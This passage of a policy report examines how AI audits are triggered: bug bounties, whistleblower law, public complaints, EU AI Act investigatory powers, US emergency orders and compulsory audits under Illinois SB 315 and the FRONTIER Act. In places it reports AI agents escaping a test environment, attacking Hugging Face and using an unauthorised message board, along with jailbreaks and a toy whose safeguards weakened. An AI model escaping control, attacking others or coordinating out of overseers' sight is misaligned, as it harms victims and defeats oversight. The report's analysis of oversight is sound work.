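A safe harbour also does not oblige the company to act on a report. From 25 March 2026, OpenAI invited the public to report safety flaws, and its own teams sort the reports (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 and notes that OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. The programme accepts attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, although a criminal could try it on thousands of people. General "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are out of scope, though OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for some of them, including those on biological risks.

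Sometimes publicity leads to an audit that no rule requires. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for which researchers held long conversations with talking toys. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told them where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics. Its safeguards weakened as the conversations went on. OpenAI cut off the manufacturer, FoloToy, which withdrew the bear and announced an internal safety audit, then resumed sales within weeks. The researchers had shown a serious fault without access to the company, but FoloToy still decided what its audit would cover.

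### Employees who report their own company

An employee may know things that customers and outside researchers can't see, such as that the company skipped a test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

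SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law itself. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their own published safety frameworks. Employees can therefore help enforce a company's voluntary testing promises by reporting tests that it included in its framework but skipped.

The employee may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on California's general whistleblower law. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

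Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Every month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally. These rules imply that the company will investigate, but they do not require an outside auditor or set any standard for the work. SB 53 also does not explicitly require the Attorney General to investigate employees' reports. Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but argues that the law's protections for whistleblowers fall short.

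A company's conduct can also undermine its written whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. It urged the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblower policies. Companies may respond to such pressure. The institute's head, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that Google had become more open about its policy.

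### Reports to a public authority

Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53. The office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would regulate frontier developers nationally, makes the same distinction. Representative Jay Obernolte and his cosponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was in committee on 17 September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

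| | SB 53 (California law) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Usual deadline for developers | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning enough to believe one occurred |
| Must officials review developers' reports? | Yes | Yes |
| Must officials review the public's reports? | No | No |
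| Does theft of a model's weights count as an incident? | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Does loss of control of a model count? | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Can officials order an extra assessment? | The law gives no such power | Yes, for very large developers |

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force during the July attack, OpenAI's 72 hours to report would have started only when it knew enough to believe that one of its models had caused a critical safety incident. Until then, any report would have had to come from Hugging Face or another outsider, and officials could have left it unread. The outsider would also have had to explain why the event qualified as a critical safety incident, which is difficult for a victim who does not yet know whose software was responsible.

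Officials would not have to read a report from the public, and reading one would not commit them to an audit. The Under Secretary could order an "ad hoc assessment" after an incident, but only of a developer that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Another clause offers a firmer trigger, although it does not mention complaints. Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. If new information convinced the IVO that its earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. A researcher could therefore send evidence directly to the IVO, which would have to notify them only if the evidence convinced it.

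Officials have some reason to put developers' reports first, because developers know more about their own systems and the public might send far more reports than a small office can read. But under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the annual incident reports to lawmakers cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so lawmakers would not learn from them how many public warnings had gone unread. Requiring officials to publish that number would expose the problem with little extra work.

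Article 85 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, but it does not have to open an audit for each one. A rejected job applicant cannot base a complaint on the Act's rules for high-risk systems until those rules take effect.

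Article 89 gives a right of complaint about general-purpose models to "downstream providers", the companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting a breach. These companies may understand a model's faults better than ordinary users do, but they also depend on its developer and may hesitate to accuse it. The European Commission can investigate, but Article 89 does not oblige it to do so whenever it receives a complaint.

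### Audits that customers and insurers demand

A large customer can insist on an audit in its contract, which gives it more leverage than most complainants have. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who leads the institute AVERI, predicted that large businesses might require audits before using AI for critical work, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Insurers could also require them before covering those businesses or the AI developers. AVERI campaigns for audits and has received money from an AI insurance company, and Brundage's forecast doesn't show that such demands are already common.

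Insurers have an incentive to demand audits, but it is limited by the amount they cover. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs at least that much. An audit that halved the risk would save the insurer $10 million a year on average, so the insurer gains by demanding one that costs $1 million. If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, halving the risk is worth $500 million a year to society but still only $10 million to the insurer, because the policy pays no more than $1 billion. So the insurer would not insist on a thorough audit that cost $15 million.

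An insurer has little reason to worry about harm to the public unless the developer is legally liable for it. Customers and insurers may therefore do most to prevent business interruptions and leaks of customers' data, because they bear much of the loss themselves.

### Faults that nobody reports

People cannot complain about harm they don't know about. An applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects may assume that someone else was better qualified. This may help explain why New York City has received so few complaints under its law on such software. The unfairness may become clear only when someone compares the results for many applicants. Organisations with access to those results are better placed to complain, and Article 85 of the EU's AI Act allows them to do so even if they were not harmed.

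Some people are also less likely to complain, perhaps because they lack time, speak another language or fear the authorities. Suppose a regulator opens an audit after 20 complaints about the same fault. If one affected person in 100 complains, the fault will have affected 2,000 people by then. In a group where only one in 1,000 complains, it will have affected 20,000. Lowering the threshold would help both groups, but the tenfold difference would remain. Unions, charities and legal clinics can reduce that difference by collecting cases from people who would not complain alone.

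Catastrophic risks are harder to handle this way, because a regulator cannot wait for large cyberattacks to accumulate as it might with reports of bad medical advice. Complaints help only if someone reports warning signs before the disaster. Employees are best placed to do that, because many of the signs appear inside the company. But they have to recognise the signs, and OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' unauthorised message board before the July attack.

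Outsiders often cannot tell what caused a fault. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the request or the user interface blocked the answer. The developer may also change the model before anyone can repeat the test. A complaint can still justify an audit without identifying the cause, as long as it provides enough evidence for someone with access to look further.

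### Sorting weak reports from serious ones

Letting anyone report problems can overwhelm the people who read the reports. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws because they had received so many worthless ones, many of them written with AI. AI developers and regulators could face the same problem on a larger scale.

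Triage, or sorting reports before investigating them, can help a great deal. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 describe serious faults, and its staff can investigate 120. If they pick reports at random, they will find two or three of the serious ones. If they first use a quick check with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, it will select 18 of the 20 serious reports and 98 of the 980 weak ones, and the staff can investigate all 116. The check still discards two serious reports, which is a reason to let people appeal or resubmit with better evidence.

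The criteria for sorting reports can matter as much as the right to complain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. An office that put the most widely reported problems first would favour common, visible faults. Ranking reports by severity would work better for rare dangers, but the office would have to act on thinner evidence.

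California already requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who raise concerns. Legislators could give a weaker version of this right to researchers and organisations that submit documented reports. Officials could still refuse to open an audit, but they would have to reply by a fixed date and explain any refusal.

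## Audits that a regulator orders in a particular case

A regulator with suitable powers that takes up a complaint can set its own questions, fine a company that withholds the answers, and order it to fix the problems the audit finds. Neither the complainant nor an auditor invited by the company has these powers. The researchers who investigated the July attack at OpenAI's invitation, for example, had to accept limits on their questions and on what they could publish.

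Without such powers, officials depend on each company's willingness to give them access, which may have little to do with how dangerous its model is. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the European Commission's position in May 2026. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, the model that had set off that spring's debate about AI and cybersecurity, but had not secured access.

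A regulator can also combine warnings that are weak evidence on their own. Suppose 5% of models have a serious security fault, and that a customer's complaint, an employee's report and a similar incident at another company are each five times as common for faulty models as for sound ones. One warning raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 21%, two raise it to 57%, and all three raise it to 87%. Each source has only one warning, so only someone who receives all three can reach 87%. The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, so three people repeating the same news story would count as one warning.

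According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed cases of lost control from summer 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. The Commission can look for a pattern by putting the same questions to every company on her list.

Regulators who order audits only on suspicion also avoid burdening other companies. If they have reason to doubt three of 40 developers, they can study those three more closely, and the other 37 don't have to take engineers off their usual work for an audit.

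### From an alert to a recall in the EU

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations and Article 93 covers corrective measures. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office carries out most of the work under them.

The process can start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can also act without an alert, for example after an incident or a complaint from a company that builds on the model.

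The Commission's next step is usually a request for information. It can ask for the documents that the Act already requires the developer to draw up, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a fault before sending a request, so it can use one to check whether there are grounds for suspicion.

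If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, even if it hasn't asked for information first. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its approval. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets officials demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to the computers that run it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were testing. Otherwise, a developer might learn which faults the evaluators were looking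 for and adjust its model or its answers.

The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to comply with certain duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before these other measures, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

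Before each step, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If during these talks the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Developers who break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The Commission can skip most of this process and order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The regulation allows this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

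### How the Commission has used these powers

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other asked about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The total number of recipients therefore does not show how many companies were asked about safety.

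In September, the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October. Around the same time, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been in which their agents attacked other organisations, which of them affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

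By early December, the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If so, it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models.

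These replies came four months after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. The researchers OpenAI invited were at its offices within nine days, and they published their report on the day Borak reported the Commission's first requests. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because its powers began only in August and it asked about matters the invited team had agreed to leave out. But a regulator that sends written questions, sets deadlines and waits for replies will seldom be the first to establish what happened.

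The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market and not those still in testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

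Under the official's reading, the Commission would have authority over an unreleased model only after the model had escaped. It could investigate the July attack, but it could not have inspected the model in June. If the Commission instead relies on the duty to assess risks during development, it could ask about a dangerous model earlier. The courts have not yet decided which reading is correct.

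### Testing, export controls and consumer protection in the US

The US government has no equivalent series of powers. In 2026 it relied on a voluntary testing scheme, an export control and an inquiry by a consumer protection agency.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the testing scheme. Developers can submit a model before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing centre in the Department of Commerce. No developer has to take part, and *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) points out that a company could leave at any time.

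Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Export controls limit what companies can supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but Sexton writes that this directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to the headline of a Wall Street Journal article that Sexton cites, talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials led to the crackdown.

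The directive partly followed the pattern of a for-cause audit. An outsider found a fault and told the government, which acted on it. But the government suspended Fable 5 without first evaluating it systematically or finding it more dangerous than its rivals. It had lifted the restrictions by the time Sexton's memo appeared on 20 August, without explaining why or describing any changes that had made the model safe. A customer could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the fault, the officials had decided it was minor, or the two sides had made a deal.

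The third route is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can act against false claims, so it is well placed to check whether a developer kept its public promises. It has weaker grounds to act if a company made no promises, or kept a weak one.

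### When voluntary testing works like a licence

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, argued in June that the testing scheme was voluntary only in name. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he calls it a licensing system. His evidence was that the government had suspended Fable 5 and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. A developer that expects the government to block an unapproved release has little choice but to seek approval.

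Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He thought even the officials did not know, and predicted they would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. They were reportedly writing one, but he doubted it would be public or good, partly because few of them had experience with frontier AI.

He also argued that delay is expensive, because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI worldwide. Restricting a model also deprives its developer of the experience needed to improve the safeguards. Ball fears that if only a few large organisations can use the best systems, they will gain too much power over everyone else.

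The government's reason was security, and Ball accepts that its concerns were legitimate. Once someone had found a jailbreak, a model that is good at hacking could do great damage while officials wrote a standard. They could use existing export controls the same day. On this view, it was reasonable to stop the model first and work out the requirements afterwards.

That argument can justify a short suspension on weak evidence. Suppose wrongly suspending a model would cost $1 billion, and leaving a dangerous one in use would cost $50 billion. If a suspension would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. But the cost of a wrong suspension grows each week, and officials have had more time to examine the model. So the case for requiring better evidence and a stated reason grows stronger the longer the suspension lasts.

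Ball's prediction about refusals was too pessimistic, since the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. But his complaint about unknown requirements is still valid, because the government gave no explanation for lifting them, so the next developer can't learn from the case how to avoid the same restrictions.

### Two proposals for the US

US House Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed two powers that would give such decisions a legal basis. The first is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft they released on 4 June. The second is in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

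The draft would let the director of CAISI order audits of a large frontier developer in addition to routine ones. The director could do so to verify compliance, to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check that the developer had made recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, such as one that follows a serious incident or a major modification. The first purpose is very broad, because the director could order an audit to verify compliance without suspecting a violation.

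The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophe at roughly the same scale as California's SB 53. An audit could trigger the Secretary's action, because an IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

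| | Extra audit (Great American AI Act draft) | Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Requires the developer to obtain another audit | Suspends or restricts a model |
| Who decides | Director of CAISI | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Any frontier developer |
| What the official must establish | That the audit is necessary for one of four purposes | An imminent catastrophic risk |
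| Written finding | The clause requires none | Required for a final order |
| Duration | One audit at a time, under a section that expires after three years | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Hearing | The clause provides none | Within the Department of Commerce, if the developer asks |

An extra audit helps officials find out whether a model or its developer has a problem, while an emergency order stops something they already believe to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also keeps a version of the extra audit, the ad hoc assessment that its Under Secretary could order for very large developers.

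Under the draft, the developer would hire a licensed IVO for the extra audit, so the government would start the audit without choosing the auditor. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any significant limits on that access.

Another clause in the draft could weaken the audits. If a company gave CAISI information in the course of the centre's duties, no government could use it to regulate the activity concerned. This would encourage companies to be frank in voluntary testing, but CAISI's duties include administering the audits, so the clause could cover audit information too. The same draft expects CAISI to refer breaches for enforcement, so Congress would have to say which rule prevails.

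### How an emergency order would run

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkfield AI, the invented company, on 1 March. At this stage the Secretary needs only a preliminary judgement, not a technical assessment. Before serving the order, the Secretary must give Larkfield notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent for that.

Larkfield has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. Larkfield can see the information the order is based on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order ends on 15 April at the latest, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

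To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one ends, with a written finding that states its factual basis. A final order made on 14 April would run until 13 July, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must state the conditions for ending it and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful breaches could lead to prison.

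Larkfield could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until the final order was issued, no court could review the provisional one, except on a claim that the law itself violates the Constitution. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire in April without issuing a final one, Larkfield could have lost 45 days of sales with no ordinary review by a judge. That is about a quarter of the selling time for a model that earns most of its money in six months.

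### What the regulator has to know first

The power to order an audit on suspicion helps little if officials have no reason to suspect anything. Formal rights of access would have helped before the July attack only if someone had known to use them.

Incident reporting duties, employee protections and complaint rights help, but they depend on somebody noticing the fault. The scientific panel can add expertise, but it also needs information from the developers. The most direct remedy is to let officials ask questions without first suspecting a problem, as Article 91 does, or order an audit just to verify compliance, as the US draft would. A regulator that asks all developers the same questions every few months is close to running a class-wide scheme.

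Staffing limits how well officials can follow up on what they learn. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for systematic testing. The Commission can appoint independent experts, and the proposed use of IVOs would also bring in outside staff, but officials still need enough expertise to choose the right questions and judge the answers.

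### Politics and legal safeguards

A regulator that chooses whom to investigate can choose badly or for the wrong reasons. Sexton notes that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently from Fable 5, though the two models had similar abilities. He asks whether officials were inclined to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. But according to Ball, the government apparently restricted OpenAI's next model as well, which complicates that suspicion. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

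Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to that dispute. The Commission could as easily become too cautious under such pressure as too harsh out of political hostility.

The FRONTIER Act addresses the complaint about unexplained decisions fairly well. If the government had suspended Fable 5 under a final order, it would have had to publish its reasons, subject to redactions, and the conditions for lifting the suspension. It would also have had to publish its reasons for lifting the order early. But the bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary "has published methods" for making one. A Secretary who never publishes methods could avoid the assessment, and developers would still not know in advance what standard they had to meet. Requiring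 the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date would close this gap and meet Ball's main objection.

To keep officials from avoiding these rules, the bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still claim another reason, such as an ordinary export concern, and a court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

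The hearing offers less protection against political motives than against simple mistakes. The Secretary, a political appointee, issues the order and then either decides the challenge to it or chooses the officer who holds the hearing. A developer can use the hearing to correct a factual error, but if it believes the Secretary acted to punish it, it would generally have to wait for the court.

EU rules do more to protect the independence of the people who carry out the tests. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to developers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence, and experts must keep the developer's secrets. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and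 technical experts can normally see the complete file, so the developer can contest the evidence without its own staff reading a competitor's secrets. The rights to reply and to see the file come late in the process, and the developer cannot use them to resist an earlier request for information or an evaluation.

Most of these safeguards protect a company that a regulator has decided to pursue and do little about one it has decided to leave alone. If officials suspend one developer's model and ignore a similar fault in a rival's, the first developer can challenge its order, but the public could not use the EU's procedural rules or the FRONTIER Act's rules on emergency orders to force an order against the rival. Officials could publish their reasons when they decline to act on a serious warning, which would at least expose a pattern of favouritism. A law that required audits of both models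 would leave officials much less room for favouritism.

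## Compulsory audits for a whole class of systems or companies

A law can require an audit of every company or system in a class, so that neither officials nor developers decide who gets audited. Illinois was the first US state to pass such a law for frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill had bipartisan support, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

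Compulsory audits matter most for companies that would not choose to be audited, such as the worst fifth of developers in the earlier example of costly disclosure.

Compulsory audits can also find faults that have not yet hurt anyone. For example, a company might keep its model's weights on a system that a skilled thief could break into. Users would notice nothing, the regulator would receive no incident report, and the company's own staff might believe the system was secure. An auditor who checks every developer's security each year might find the weakness before a thief does.

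Competition can make a voluntary audit cost a developer far more than the fee. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and delays a release by three weeks, and a developer that launches three weeks after its rival loses $300 million in sales. A developer that volunteers alone loses $305 million in total. If the law requires both companies to be audited and delays them equally, neither loses customers to the other and each pays about $5 million, though customers wait longer for both models. If the rival is just outside the class the law covers, the audited developer still loses the sales.

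Being audited also carries no stigma when everyone has to do it. A listed company's annual financial audit doesn't alarm its shareholders, for example. But customers and investors may treat an investigation of a single company as a sign of guilt, which can make officials reluctant to open one on weak evidence.

### How a law draws the class

Lawmakers want to cover dangerous systems and exempt the rest, but officials need a rule they can apply before anyone has examined a system. Lawmakers therefore use measures that are correlated with danger.

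Training compute is the usual starting point for deciding which systems or companies must be audited. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether the rule will apply. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers a company as soon as it starts to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training, but not the computation a model uses when it answers. Counting the later training partly corrects a weakness that Brundage and colleagues saw in early rules.

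A fixed compute line also misses more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028 and fall outside the class, although it would be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the line at least every two years, taking efficiency gains into account, but the Under Secretary could only raise it. Raising the line would help if many models above it turned out to be harmless, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover small, efficient models that turned out to be dangerous.

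According to Levi and colleagues, New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, sets the same compute threshold but also requires the computing to have cost more than $100 million. A model could fall outside that class simply because computing had become cheaper.

Revenue thresholds spare start-ups and universities that could not easily pay for an audit. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company can train a powerful model long before it has much to sell. Development spending is a better guide, since the most capable systems are expensive to build, but it misses a developer that gets similar results for less. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold could cross it by investing more in safety.

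A class can instead depend on what a system is for. This approach covers a small program that rejects job applicants unfairly, which a compute threshold would miss. It works less well for general models, because their developers can't list everything customers will do with them.

Because releases are public, the law can use them to trigger an audit of each new model. But developers update their systems so often that lawmakers have to define how large a change counts as a new release. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Under Secretary to set criteria for a "substantial modification", and its examples include new features and the publication of a model's weights. A company that makes such a modification must publish a report on the model, but the modification does not automatically trigger an audit.

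### Six invented developers

SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both begin with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and then diverge. Illinois requires annual audits of developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act looks at the previous 36 months and has two tiers with audit duties:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
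- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The table shows how both sets of rules would apply to six invented developers, including Larkfield AI from earlier sections, if the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act had become law and the audit duties had begun. None of them has affiliates.

| Developer | Training operations | Revenue, last calendar year | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Audit under SB 315? | FRONTIER Act audit tier |
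|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield AI | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $4 billion | $7 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Very large |
| Quarry | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $3 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion | Yes | Large |
| Marlow | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $900 million | $2 billion | $600 million | Yes | None |
| Brightwater | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $30 million | $60 million | $2 billion | No | Large |
| Osprey | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | None | None | $12 billion | No | None |
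| Tarn | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2 billion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | No | None |

Osprey has trained the largest model in the table and spent $12 billion, but it would face neither audit because it sells nothing. It could be using that model every day to write code and run experiments. The FRONTIER Act would still require it to report critical safety incidents, like any frontier developer, but nobody would have to check its safeguards. Congress could close this gap by requiring either the revenue or the spending instead of both. Osprey and Quarry would then be very large developers and Marlow a large one. The change would probably add few companies, because the compute threshold already excludes ordinary businesses.

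Tarn has plenty of money, but its specialised model for designing proteins falls below the compute line in both laws.

The federal bill and the Illinois law each cover some companies that the other does not. Only the federal bill covers Brightwater, which has spent heavily and sold little, while Marlow, which has a profitable business and a modest AI budget, falls only under the Illinois law. Under the rule on affiliates, if a corporation with $100 billion in revenue owned a company like Osprey, the parent's revenue would count and both laws would apply.

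The laws also differ in how soon they cover a company that has grown. A company whose revenue passed $500 million in March 2028 would not enter the Illinois class until January 2029, and would then have 90 days to retain an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, totals are recalculated on the first day of each month. Once the duties have begun, the Act also gives a new member of either tier 90 days.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act required every large frontier developer to undergo audits of both its compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. The draft set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year, so Marlow and Quarry would have faced both audits. The July bill requires the adequacy audit only in the top tier.

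### What the auditor has to check

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The Act requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and publish information about new models. The auditor would therefore have to explain a deviation if a company followed its whole framework but hid an incident.

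The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and an annual audit begin a year later. According to Levi and colleagues, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit for large developers is narrower and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. Very large developers need this audit too, and must also retain an IVO, the licensed private auditor described earlier, to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO reports at least every six months, and its work also covers models the company uses only internally.

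Suppose Larkfield's framework promises an extra filter for any model that answers more than half the questions in a test of dangerous biology. Its new model answers 45%, and the company releases it without the filter. An auditor who checks only compliance would confirm that Larkfield kept its promise. An IVO could object that the model answers 60% when it can search the internet, or that a model becomes dangerous well below a score of 50%.

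A compliance audit can even reward weak promises. Larkfield could more easily break a promise to finish a particular test before every release than a promise to "consider further safeguards where appropriate", so it would have a reason to replace the precise promise with the vague one. If the change were significant, the FRONTIER Act would require Larkfield to publish a justification within 30 days, but the company would not need anyone's permission.

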